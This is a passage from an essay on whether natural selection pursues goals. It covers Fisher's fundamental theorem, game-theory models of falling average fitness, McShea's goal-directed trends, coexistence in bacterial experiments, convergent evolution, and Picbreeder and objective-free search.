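Early readers thought Fisher had proved that selection always raises a population's average fitness. One of them, the geneticist Sewall Wright, pictured evolution as a landscape where height stands for average fitness and each population climbs the nearest peak. A population may get stuck on a low peak, because selection alone cannot move it downhill. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) describes Wright's proposed way out. In a small population, chance can change the common combinations of genes enough to move the population downhill and across a valley to the foot of a higher peak.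 Selection then moves it up.

Fisher's theorem also doesn't show that average fitness always rises. Price pointed out in 1972 that the theorem concerns only part of the change in average fitness. The formula uses the same average effects for both generations, so it gives the average fitness we would find if every gene variant kept its previous effect, but these effects often change. According to Birch, Fisher was surely aware of this, because he had constructed an example in which average fitness falls.

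The biologist Alan Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, works through a case with three genotypes (combinations of two gene variants) that have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of a population. In the first year of random mating, the spread of the better variant adds 0.0114 to average fitness. Mating also sorts the variants into new pairs, which reduces average fitness by 0.0041, so the total gain is about 0.0074. Grafen then supposes that the habitat has room for only a fixed number of organisms. Crowding now cancels the whole gain, and average fitness is 1 every year. The better variant still spreads exactly as fast as before, so we cannot tell from a flat average whether selection is at work.

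Grafen thinks that Fisher's partial change is the right measure of natural selection, and that it captures Darwin's idea of an improving process. He argues that selection works without foresight, so later changes in fitness, such as those caused by new crowding or new rivals, shouldn't count as part of it. Birch replies that selection often causes these changes, because it alters how common each variant is, and the variants' effects depend on how common they are. He also considers the suggestion that Fisher's theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. He finds this empty in the cases that matter, because selection in those cases cannot act without changing that environment.

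This dispute is partly about what to call selection, and neither side expects average fitness always to rise. Grafen has good grounds for saying that selection improves a population by the standard of the moment, but those improvements don't necessarily accumulate.

### How selection lowers average fitness

The improvements do not add up in a population that plays the *prisoner's dilemma* from game theory. Animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Offspring behave as their parent did.

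Let $p$ be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability $p$ and so averages $3p$ offspring. A defector averages $5p + (1-p)$, or $1 + 4p$. The average over the whole population is

$$p \cdot 3p + (1-p)(1+4p) = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

Defectors always have $1 + p$ more offspring than cooperators, where $p$ is the share of cooperators in the population, so selection always favours defectors. As they spread, the average number of offspring keeps falling, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

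| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 4.00 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Fisher's theorem holds throughout this decline. When the two types are equally common, average fitness is 2.25 and the variance in fitness is 0.5625. Dividing the variance by the average gives a predicted gain of 0.25. After one generation, cooperators have fallen from a half to a third of the population. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the average would be 2.5, as predicted. But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, which brings the overall average to about 1.89. The change in the mix of types raised average fitness by the predicted 0.25, but the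 fall in both types' offspring numbers lowered it by about 0.61.

Birch gives the general reason. When an organism's fitness depends on how common the different types are, selection can favour a gene that leaves the rest of the population worse off as it spreads. The population may then settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where each individual is doing the best it can given what the others do, even though all would do better under some other arrangement. For example, a lone cooperator in a population of defectors would leave no offspring.

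This is a problem for the view that selection aims to make populations thrive. If someone adds cooperators to the population of defectors, the defectors exploit them, the cooperators die out, and average fitness returns to 1. It returns there from every mixture that includes defectors. By the tests that the marble passes, the population is heading for the lowest average fitness available to it.

Grafen simulates a milder case, in which two animals contest a resource worth 2.5 offspring. Each animal has a baseline of 5 offspring. "Hawks" fight for the resource, and the loser of a fight has 5 fewer offspring. "Doves" share it with each other and give way to hawks. When hawks start at 10% of the population, selection raises their share to 14% in five generations. In another simulation, with different genetics, their share starts at 85% and falls to 69% in the same time. Both populations are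 moving towards an even split of hawks and doves. With these payoffs and no crowding, a population of doves would average 6.25 offspring per animal, compared with about 5.63 at the even split, but doves cannot keep that higher average because a hawk among them would have even more offspring.

### Goals in organisms, none in the process

Most biologists would say that evolution has no goals, although its products do. Okasha recounts that Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* in 1958 for the goal-directedness of living things. Pittendrigh wanted to distinguish it from discredited kinds of teleology (explanation by purposes), such as the idea that evolution unfolds according to a plan.

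The biologist Ernst Mayr gave teleonomy a more definite meaning. A teleonomic process has an end point at which it stops, and a program that evolved earlier guides it there. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen stops when it arrives, and Mayr would say that its DNA contained the instructions before it set off. The future therefore doesn't have to cause the present. Evolution has no such end point, and nobody has found a program that guides it.

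But Okasha thinks the genetic program is at best a metaphor. What genes do often depends on conditions around them, and the genome responds to those conditions more than it determines what happens. That weakens Mayr's contrast between organisms and evolution. If a program isn't what gives a bacterium its goal, evolution's lack of a program doesn't show that it has no goal.

A better test is Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent, which is that its traits serve a single overall goal. He calls this *unity of purpose*, and most organisms pass most of the time. He describes a fruit fly that does not quite pass. Males with a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm that carry a Y, because genes on the X disrupt them. This benefits the X chromosome but lowers the fly's output of viable sperm. An ant with a particular parasite fails in another way. Every evening it climbs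 a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs a sheep to complete its life cycle, so this behaviour benefits the parasite and can't be explained by what is good for the ant.

Okasha distrusts talk of "Mother Nature", which treats natural selection itself as the agent. By his own test, selection does much worse than the fly, because it often counteracts its own effects. It makes cheetahs faster and also makes gazelles better at escaping them. Even within one species, it can spread a gene that harms its carrier and then spread other genes that suppress that gene.

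The goals of organisms have limits too. Researchers in a project called Formal Darwinism have tried to prove that selection leads organisms to behave as if maximising their fitness. Birch doubts that they have succeeded, partly because of a simple case. Suppose that the fittest type of organism needs two different variants of a gene, A and B, and that every member of a population has one of each. After one round of random mating, only half of their offspring will have both variants. The other half will be less fit, because they will have either two As or two Bs. Something similar happens with the sickle-cell variant, one copy of which protects against malaria while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Birch concludes that biologists should look for conditions under which selection maximises fitness, and then show that a particular trait evolved under them. This seems a sensible way to treat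 claims about goals as well.

### McShea's case for goals in evolution

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks the standard view rules out goals too quickly. In 2023 he argued that large-scale evolution probably is goal-directed, without any mind or spirit to guide it. He starts from Nagel's two signs of a goal, persistence and plasticity, and adds a claim about what produces them.

He thinks that nearly every goal-directed thing sits inside something larger that guides it, which he calls a *field*. A sea turtle, for example, uses the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. If a current carries the turtle off course, the magnetic field is there too, so the turtle can correct its route. The turtle's brain matters, but the information about where the beach lies comes from outside. A field in this sense must be physical, extend well beyond the thing it guides, and change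 slowly compared with it. A billiard ball that hits another is not a field, because it affects the other ball only at the point of contact.

This account removes the old worry that a goal would have to act from the future. The turtle can head for a beach it has not reached because it responds to the magnetic field around it now.

McShea takes the field for a lineage (a line of descent, such as a species and its descendants) to be the ecology around it. His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. More than 130,000 years ago, some of these rails reached the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators. They could feed and nest on the ground, and if they flew, the wind might blow them out to sea. They evolved to be flightless, then died out when the sea covered the island. When the island emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonised it and lost the power of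 flight a second time. On a much larger scale, the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, which began about 2.5 billion years ago, moved most lineages of microbes towards tolerating oxygen over more than 500 million years.

McShea then reviews trends that biologists have proposed for the whole history of life, including trends towards larger bodies, better adaptation and more levels of organisation (from bacteria to complex cells to many-celled organisms to colonies). Biologists have documented only a few of them. He argues that a proposed trend was goal-directed to some degree if it occurred, recovers from disturbances and was caused by a physical field. He thinks most of the proposed causes count as such fields.

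He does not claim that the results were inevitable. A lineage can fail to progress, just as a homing torpedo can miss its ship. The goal can also be general. A trend towards intelligence could lead to octopuses as easily as to people, in the way that wanting to eat does not determine what somebody has for dinner. Chance trends don't count as goal-directed, even if they look persistent. If a lineage gets larger because food becomes plentiful, larger again because of a new predator, smaller in a famine and larger when the climate cools, no single field guided it.

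One objection is that this only redescribes natural selection. McShea agrees, and says he wants to show that selection has the same structure as other goal-directed systems. Another objection is that the theory is too broad. Under it, the marble in its bowl is slightly goal-directed, which McShea also accepts. Even chemical biases in mutation count as goal-directed. In the virus that causes Covid-19, copying errors tend to replace other chemical letters with one particular letter. That letter becomes more common until it harms the virus enough for selection to prevent any further increase. McShea considers the approach to that balance goal-directed, although it doesn't obviously benefit the virus.

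If we take goals in this thin sense, McShea's argument works well for the rails on Aldabra. The claim that rails on islands without predators head towards flightlessness helps us predict what will happen if another flock arrives, whereas the claim that the lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything. But this sense is so thin that it also covers the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, who return to the same state from many starting points even though it is bad for all of them.

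### Body size and lower limits

McShea regards the trend towards larger bodies as documented, but it is a hard test of his theory because two different processes could produce it. In a *driven* trend, some advantage of being large pushes lineages towards larger sizes, whatever size they have reached. In a *passive* trend there is no such push, but lineages start near a lower limit, such as the smallest size at which a bird's body can work, so they have little room to evolve except towards larger sizes.

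A simple model shows how a passive trend arises. Each lineage has a whole-number size of at least 1, and at every step it becomes one size larger or smaller with equal probability, except that a lineage at size 1 stays there when it would otherwise shrink. Lineages that start at size 1 have an average size of 1.5 after one step, 2 after three steps and about 2.2 after four. By then the largest have reached size 5, but the most common size is still 1. If the lineages start at size 10 instead, the average remains exactly 10 for nine steps, because the limit has not yet stopped any of them from shrinking.

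McShea counts a passive trend as goal-directed if the limit is physical. He compares lineages to atoms in a balloon. Each atom bounces freely, but if somebody carries the balloon across the room, the atoms on average move with it. He does not count a trend whose limit comes from logic or arithmetic. An animal cannot have fewer than zero limbs or fewer than one type of cell, so a group that starts near those numbers can only stay there or go up, but nothing physical stops it from going lower.

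The distinction between physical and arithmetic limits is the weakest part of McShea's case. The lineages in the example behave the same whether size 1 is a limit of physiology or of arithmetic, so the distinction cannot rest on how they respond to disturbance. McShea could reply that he is classifying causes, and that a physical limit can move. If the climate cools and the smallest birds die, the lineages near the limit do move up, like atoms near the wall of the balloon. But that shows at most that something keeps birds above a minimum size, not that anything makes them large. Lineages at size 10 were not on an upward course before a disturbance, so they do not return to one afterwards.

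A driven trend would be a better candidate. In a driven trend towards large size, we would expect large species to have descendants that are larger more often than smaller, and the smallest species to become rarer or disappear. Bacteria are still tiny and common, which is evidence against a push towards large size across all life. Some groups of animals may well have experienced such a push, but it would need a steady cause, or the trend would be the kind of accident that McShea excludes. His theory is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a verdict on the history of life, though he admits that the checking is hard. For example, the number of species has recovered after mass extinctions, but it is unclear how fast or how often it must recover before we can rule out chance.

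### Survival, fitness and a moving standard

According to Stanley, the need to survive and reproduce is a constraint, like a lower limit on size, and the first organism had already met it. The Price equation helps show how far this view rules out an objective.

Natural selection depends on how many offspring organisms leave, as well as on whether they leave any. All four dandelions survive and reproduce, but selection still acts on them because some leave three descendants and others leave one. If every organism that survived and reproduced left the same number of offspring, selection would stop once all of them did so, because fitness would no longer vary and the covariance would be zero.

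Stanley is right in another respect, however, because life has no final level of fitness to reach. In a population of steady size, each organism leaves on average one descendant. This is as true of oak trees in an old forest as it was of early microbes once they had filled their pond. Selection is like an employer who promotes the best tenth of the staff every year. The ranking matters a great deal to the staff each time, but no standard of work would make the promotions complete.

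The ranking also changes over time. Grafen stresses that selection, and any measurement of it, belongs to a particular moment. On Fisher's definition, even a single organism's fitness changes during its life, because it depends on the organism's age and prospects at the time. Which types do best may change with the climate, or because of selection itself, as when defectors spread and use up the cooperators they depend on. If three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, selection can favour each in turn for ever without making the population better at anything.

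Talk of goals is easier to justify when what selection favours changes slowly. Birch discusses Peter Hammerstein's comparison of an evolving population to a tram. The population makes temporary stops that depend on its genetic details, and new mutations may eventually carry it to a final stop, where each organism does as well as it can given what the others do. Other theorists have pointed out that the population will reach the final stop only if the selection pressures on the trait stay the same along the way. They expect a population in a newly colonised habitat to be at one of the earlier stops.

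Selection moves a lineage towards whatever does better in its present circumstances, and the movement looks goal-directed for as long as those circumstances last. On Aldabra, for example, predators were absent long enough for flightless rails to evolve on two separate occasions. Saying that selection pursues fitness is misleading because it implies a single scale on which a modern rail ranks above a Cambrian worm, when the two never competed and no ranking covers both.

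An organism's circumstances include the other members of its species, so being different from them can be an advantage. Birch describes models in which selection brings a population to a point where its common type is less fit than any slightly different type. The population then splits, and the parts evolve in different directions.

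## How separate niches turn one selection process into many outcomes

A population that has split in this way stays split only if neither part drives out the other. According to the principle of *competitive exclusion*, when two types depend on the same limited resource and use it in the same way, the better competitor eventually replaces the other, even if its advantage is small. Suppose a bacterial strain starts as one cell in a million and grows 1% faster per generation than its rivals. It would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, or about seven months in Lenski's flasks.

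This often did not happen in the flasks. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that several branches with different mutations lived side by side for long periods. The usual explanation is that the survivors occupy different niches. But a single type that was best at everything would take over all the niches, so we also need to explain why no such type evolves.

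### A trade-off between two foods

The other half is a *trade-off*, in which an organism gets better at one task only by getting worse at another. Suppose an organism has a trait $x$, between 0 and 1, that sets how it divides its equipment between two foods. When food is plentiful, it takes up $x^k$ units of the first food and $(1-x)^k$ units of the second. A specialist, with $x = 1$ or $x = 0$, takes up 1 unit in total, whatever the value of $k$.

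The middle type has $x = ½$, and the total amount of food it takes up depends on $k$. If $k = 2$, it takes up 0.25 units of each food, or 0.5 in total. Half the equipment does much less than half the job, as with an amphibious car that is poor both on the road and on the water. If $k = ½$, it takes up about 0.71 units of each food, or 1.41 in total. It is then like a pocketknife that opens letters and peels apples almost as well as the proper tools.

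These totals show that specialising pays when $k = 2$, but they don't explain why both specialists survive. Competition for the shared food does. Suppose that each generation receives one unit of each food per organism, and that the organisms divide each food in proportion to how fast they take it up. An organism of type $x$ then gets

$$w(x) = \frac{x^k}{A} + \frac{(1-x)^k}{B}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the population's average rates of uptake for the two foods. If more organisms are good at eating the first food, $A$ is larger and each of them gets less of it.

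In a population of specialists where 80% eat the first food and 20% eat the second, each member of the majority gets 1.25 units and each member of the minority gets 5. The minority therefore leaves more offspring, and its share grows until the two types are equally common and everyone gets 2 units. Specialists in the first food would have the same advantage if they were the minority, so either type recovers when it becomes rare.

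We can now add a few newcomers of another type and compare their intake with the residents, who get 2 units each in both populations.

| Resident population | Rare newcomer | Newcomer's intake if k = 2 | Newcomer's intake if k = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle types only | Specialist | 4 | 1.41 |
| Equal numbers of the two specialists | Middle type | 1 | 2.83 |

With $k = 2$, specialists can invade a population of middle types, but middle types cannot invade a population of specialists, so both specialists remain. With $k = ½$, the middle type invades and the specialists die out, even though there are still two foods.

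Selection can also produce the two specialists by small steps from a single type. If every organism starts at $x = 0.7$, the second food is less crowded, and a mutant at 0.69 gets slightly more than 2 units. The population moves towards the middle for either value of $k$. If $k = ½$, a mutant at 0.6 or 0.4 then gets 1.99 units, so the population stays there. If $k = 2$, either mutant gets 2.08. Organisms on both sides of the middle do better than those at the middle, and the population splits as in the models Birch describes.

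The example is greatly simplified. It assumes that its organisms can live on either food alone and that they breed true. In a sexual species, matings between the two specialists might keep producing middle types, so the population might not split unless each kind mated mostly with its own.

### Pseudomonas in still and shaken vials

In 1998 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano published an experiment in which they varied the number of niches while keeping the food and the starting bacteria the same. They started each population from a single ancestral type of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium that needs oxygen, in a small vial of broth. They left some vials still, so that conditions near the surface differed from those lower down, and shook the others to keep the broth uniform. Every day they spread samples on plates and sorted the colonies by shape, which is an inherited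 trait.

After three days, every still vial contained three main types. The ancestral "smooth" type grew in the broth, while "wrinkly spreaders" stuck to one another and formed a mat at the surface, where there was more oxygen. The third type, the "fuzzy spreader", had an advantage that Rainey and Travisano could not identify. In the shaken vials they found only the smooth type.

Rainey and Travisano then tested whether the variety would last without the spatial structure that had produced it. They let ten populations diversify for a week in still vials, then used a sample from each to start two new populations, one still and one shaken. The still populations kept their variety, but the shaken ones quickly lost much of theirs. When the researchers moved the shaken populations back to still vials, the variety returned.

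The researchers also tested whether being rare was an advantage by putting each type into a population of another type that outnumbered it by about a hundred to one. The rare type increased its share in five of the six combinations, and the exception was the fuzzy spreader among wrinkly spreaders. Wrinkly spreaders do worse as they become common, partly because their mat gets too heavy to support itself and sinks, taking them away from the oxygen.

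The population in each still vial split into different types, but separate histories diverged little, because nearly the same three types evolved every time. Large populations probably made the outcome more repeatable, since they produce so many mutants that each niche soon has a suitable one. In vials a hundredth of the size, the results were far less predictable. Even in the larger vials, the rarer types differed from one vial to the next.

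The return of the lost types also makes it harder to tell the food hall from the street. The food hall's manager replaces a noodle stall with another noodle stall because she wants twenty different stalls. Missing types also return in a still vial, but only because mutants that can use each niche multiply there. We would therefore need to see the manager bring in a noodle stall when another kind of stall would earn more to recognise her as a manager.

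### How organisms make niches for one another

The two-food example fixes the number of niches in advance, but living things often create new ones. In one of Lenski's flasks, the bacteria that grow on acetate had no niche until other bacteria released acetate as a waste product of glucose metabolism. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that many of the twelve populations have evolved simple ecosystems of two or more lineages, though it is unclear whether the same mechanism usually lets them coexist.

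The flask where bacteria evolved to use citrate shows how one niche can lead to another. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, some of its bacteria had adapted early on to feed on acetate that others released. This seems to have changed their metabolism so that citrate, which had been harmful to them, became slightly useful. Their descendants became much better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold.

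Bacteria that could not eat citrate coexisted with the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before going extinct. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) explain in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that the non-users lived on the daily glucose and on other carbon compounds that the citrate users released. Their niche was less secure than one that depends only on the laboratory's supply of sugar, because it depended partly on their competitors.

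This makes it hard to list niches in advance. A list of the foods in the original flask could have included glucose and citrate, but it would have left out acetate, even though adapting to acetate was apparently one of the steps that led to citrate use.

### Replaying the citrate flask

The twelve populations of *E. coli* are mainly evidence about divergence between histories, though for about the first 15 years they looked like evidence against it. All twelve evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness, and most reached very similar levels of fitness. They also began growing soon after each transfer to fresh food, whereas their ancestor took about an hour. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, recall that Lenski at first thought the populations were all following the same path and changed his mind when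 one of them began using citrate. That change, the experiment's best-known example of divergence, appeared only after 30,000 generations.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, point out that biologists had long debated the role of such accidents of history but had rarely tested it. Citrate use may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only one population had accumulated.

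The laboratory could test these explanations because it freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them. If a single rare mutation was responsible, bacteria from any date should have had the same small chance of evolving citrate use. The researchers restarted the population from 16 points in its history and ran thousands of replays. Citrate use evolved again only in populations started with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so at least one important mutation had probably occurred by then.

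Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, asked why E. coli had taken so long to evolve citrate use. As Blount and colleagues summarise the findings, citrate use would have given the ancestor a slight advantage, but mutants that grew much better on glucose were spreading and outcompeted the rare citrate users. The glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations, some apparently adaptations to acetate, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, strong new glucose mutants had stopped taking over the flask, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

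Selection didn't favour the early mutations because they would lead to citrate use, just as nobody built the first vacuum tubes to make a computer. But the result also depends on how the laboratory runs the experiment. Blount and colleagues mention a separate study in which researchers obtained new citrate-using mutants by selecting for that ability intensely and for a long time. The long wait in Lenski's flasks therefore shows how hard it is for *E. coli* to evolve citrate use when it also receives fresh glucose every day, but that history may not be the only route.

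Sometimes a new niche erases much of the effect of a population's history. In another experiment that Blount and colleagues describe, Travisano and others took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them the sugar maltose instead of glucose. The populations differed greatly at first in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations on it their fitness was much more similar.

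Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species and found that replicate populations often became alike in overall fitness, but less so in the traits behind that fitness and still less in their genes. Selection was also less able to make populations alike if they had been separated for longer or had lived in more different environments.

### Lizards, woodpeckers and the tape of life

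Similar trials have occurred in nature on a larger scale. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* gives the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean as a famous example of repeated *adaptive radiation*, in which one ancestral group produces many species with different ways of life. On each of the larger islands, short-legged species creep along twigs, while long-legged species run on tree trunks and the ground. Twig lizards are mostly more closely related to other lizards on their own island than to twig lizards elsewhere, so the same body type must have evolved several times.

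The lizards show the same pattern as the still vials, with different forms on each island and similar forms across islands. Niches can explain both, because selection favours different legs on twigs than on broad trunks, and every large island has both. Experiments support this. Blount and colleagues report that lizards evolved shorter limbs when researchers made them live on narrow perches.

Conway Morris, who disagrees with Gould about replaying the tape of life, thinks most of evolution works like this. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that follows the easiest path downhill and inevitably reaches the ocean. One case in his *Evolution* (2010) is the rotating motor that drives the whip-like flagellum of many microbes. It evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another ancient group of single-celled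 organisms.

Blount and colleagues accept that convergence is more common than most biologists would have guessed twenty years earlier, but they point out that a list of such cases doesn't show how often convergence happens. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivorans (the group that includes cats and dogs), once among the extinct creodonts and once among South American marsupials. Nobody knows how many other predators lived in similar conditions and never evolved them. Many animals have also evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses, chameleons and human beings.

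It is also unclear how similar two results must be to count as the same. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood and pull them out. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. They have converged if we compare how they get food, but not if we compare their anatomy. We had the same difficulty deciding whether a mouse wants food in general or a particular piece of cheddar.

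Blount and colleagues think history accounts for much of the difference, since birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks. History also helps determine which niches are open. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its birds came to include kiwis, moas and flightless parrots. If a finite set of niches alone determined the result, New Zealand's wildlife should look much more like that of other temperate countries than it does.

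The strongest pattern in the evidence is that close relatives converge more often than distant ones. They inherit similar genes and ways of developing, and tend to use their surroundings in similar ways. This pattern is not enough to support Conway Morris's case. The lizards of neighbouring islands are good evidence that *Anolis* would produce twig lizards again, but only weak evidence that a replay from the first cells would produce lizards. Gould's doubts are most convincing over these longer spans, where there are no replays to test them.

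### Predicting which features recur

In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar try to say when we should expect a feature to appear again. They separate the conditions that lead to convergence from the result. Their main example is the similar body shape of sharks and dolphins, whose distant ancestors looked very different. The *attractor state* is the streamlined body. The *selection pressures* are the physics of moving through water and the need to swim fast without wasting energy. The *basin* is the range of starting points from which those pressures lead to that body, in this case animals that hunt fish in a certain way.

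An animal has to enter the basin before the pressures can have this effect. Kulveit and Hadshar think an animal needs a backbone to enter this one, because invertebrates in the same sea don't evolve that shape. Every case of convergence therefore depends on some earlier event that could have gone differently. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that either Gould or Conway Morris is right in general, and their dispute becomes a question of how wide each basin is.

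Kulveit and Hadshar also warn against treating a common feature as a convergent one. Many animals have hooves, but Kulveit and Hadshar attribute this to a common ancestor, so it shows only that hooves do no great harm. Independent origins are much better evidence of convergence. Multicellular bodies, for example, have evolved at least 11 times, and they suggest this is because dividing up work is beneficial, which also leads people to specialise and trade. A feature that recurs in biology, culture and technology has a wider basin than one found only in vertebrates, and they would more readily expect it in advanced AI.

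Kulveit and Hadshar are more cautious about agency. The intentional stance helps us predict the behaviour of many animals, but to predict it well we usually also need to know their habits, instincts and limitations. Kulveit and Hadshar guess that more coherent behaviour requires more information processing, and that the gain often doesn't justify it. They also say that AI researchers often assume certain properties, such as the pursuit of power, are convergent without asking what the convergence depends on.

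The weakness of their scheme is that we can easily draw the basin after seeing the result. If an animal in the sea does not become streamlined, we can always say that it was outside the basin. Blount and colleagues see a similar risk of circularity in their own field, where biologists often infer the number of good solutions from experiments and then use that number to explain the same experiments. Kulveit and Hadshar advise starting with a guess about a pressure, working out where it should apply and then checking. Rainey and Travisano could do this in their vials. If a mat at the surface helps the bacteria because of the oxygen there, mixing the broth should remove the advantage, and the wrinkly spreaders did not arise when Rainey and Travisano shook it. It is much harder to mark out a basin for intelligence, since nobody can remove one suspected cause and rerun the history of apes or crows.

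### What the surviving types reveal

In the two-food example, usually no more than two types can last. All the survivors must get the same amount of food, because otherwise the best-fed type would take over. Two types already determine how crowded each food is, so a third could last only if it got exactly as much food as they do. When $k$ is exactly 1, every type gets the same amount, so any number can coexist until chance removes some.

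Two types that persist and recover when rare are therefore good evidence of at least two niches, even if we can see only one. In the glucose flask with two lasting lineages, for example, the second niche depended on acetate, which the researchers had not supplied. But a single surviving type is not good evidence of a single niche. With $k = ½$, one generalist eats both foods, so a lone survivor may live in a uniform environment or in a varied one with a mild trade-off. A niche may also be open but empty, as the citrate niche was for 31,000 generations in one flask and still was in the other eleven at the last count.

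We can't tell from the number of types whether the selecting process has an objective. Cells that left more descendants became more common in both the still and the shaken vials, but because the broth differed, three main types lasted in the still vials and only one in the shaken vials. A process with an objective could also produce variety. If a landlord always let an empty shop to whoever would earn the most there, the street would probably fill with different businesses, because a second bakery would have to share customers with the first.

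Someone could also produce the variety on purpose. A technician could keep three types of bacteria in a shaken vial by sorting them every day and restocking the vial with equal numbers of each, much as programmers build artificial niches into some search algorithms. We could not distinguish this vial from a still one by counting the types. We could tell them apart by shaking the still vial, which would lose most of its variety, or by stopping the daily sorting and restocking, after which the technician's vial would lose its variety too.

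## Search algorithms that work without a target

A programmer writes the rule that a search algorithm uses to rank results, so researchers can read the rule instead of inferring it. They can also change only that rule and rerun the search, which they cannot do with the history of life. Stanley's case against objectives comes largely from experiments of this kind.

Most of them use *evolutionary algorithms*. Such a program starts with a population of random candidates, such as controllers for a robot. It scores each one, makes slightly altered copies of the best, discards most of the others and repeats the cycle for many generations. Programmers usually write a score that measures how close a candidate comes to the result they want.

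### Picbreeder

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that computed the colour of each point from its position. A visitor picked one or more parents from a set of pictures, the site displayed their mutated offspring, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

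According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the vast majority of the pictures these networks can produce are uninterpretable blobs. Visitors nevertheless found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull and a butterfly, often without looking for a particular picture. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that Stanley, who helped to create the site, was breeding from a picture resembling an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like a car's wheels. He soon bred a recognisable car from it. The records also include a car descended from a face, with an eye and a frog among the pictures in between.

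*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) points out that each visitor selected pictures they found pleasing or interesting, although there was no target picture. As with the vacuum tube, people had goals at each step, but the eventual result was not one of them.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, Stanley claims more boldly that people found almost all the interesting pictures only because they weren't looking for them. He says that visitors who wanted a particular image, such as an apple, usually failed. Nobody can tell from the site's records how often that happened, because visitors who gave up published nothing. And if few visitors aimed for something specific, few discoveries would have come from aiming, even if it worked well.

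A direct test supports him better. In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) gave an evolutionary algorithm pictures from the site as explicit targets, and it failed to reproduce them. They argue that the algorithm did not cause the failure, since it had produced the same pictures when people did the selecting.

### The stepping-stone argument

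Stanley explains the failure by what he calls *stepping stones*, earlier results that lie a short step away from later ones. The stepping stones to a distant result often do not resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them. A search for a car, for example, would have discarded the alien face whose eyes later became the wheels. Such a search keeps the nearby candidate that looks most like the target, then reaches a dead end where every small change lowers the score.

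Computer scientists call a problem *deceptive* when following the score leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in, which seems to make matters worse.

Stanley goes too far when he says that all hard problems are deceptive. He and Joel Lehman, his main collaborator on this work, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not solve it in a reasonable time, which makes the claim close to true by definition. A combination lock is hard without being misleading, because a wrong combination gives a thief no hint about the right one. It also offers no stepping stones to collect.

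The argument also doesn't rule out rewarding the right steps. A piano teacher gives a beginner scales, then easy pieces, then harder ones, rather than scoring her by how much she sounds like a concert pianist. Programmers sometimes train robots on graded tasks in the same way, but Lehman and Stanley reply that this requires programmers to know the steps in advance. They may know them for a familiar skill, but they usually won't for an invention that nobody has made yet.

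The harm a target does also depends on the search method. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections together. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* reports that gradient descent can reproduce the Picbreeder skull almost exactly when given it as a target. A search with an explicit target can therefore succeed, even for one of the pictures that Stanley uses to argue against targets.

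The copy may still be worse in some respects. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that a network trained to reproduce the Picbreeder butterfly had a far less regular internal organisation than the original, although the two pictures were nearly identical. Nobody could have set the skull as a target in this form until a visitor had found it, so gradient descent was copying a discovery, which is easier than making one.

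### How novelty search works

The car that began as a face gave Stanley the idea for *novelty search*, which he and Lehman first published in 2008. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones, even if this brings it no closer to a solution. The hope is that some of the new behaviours will be stepping stones to one.

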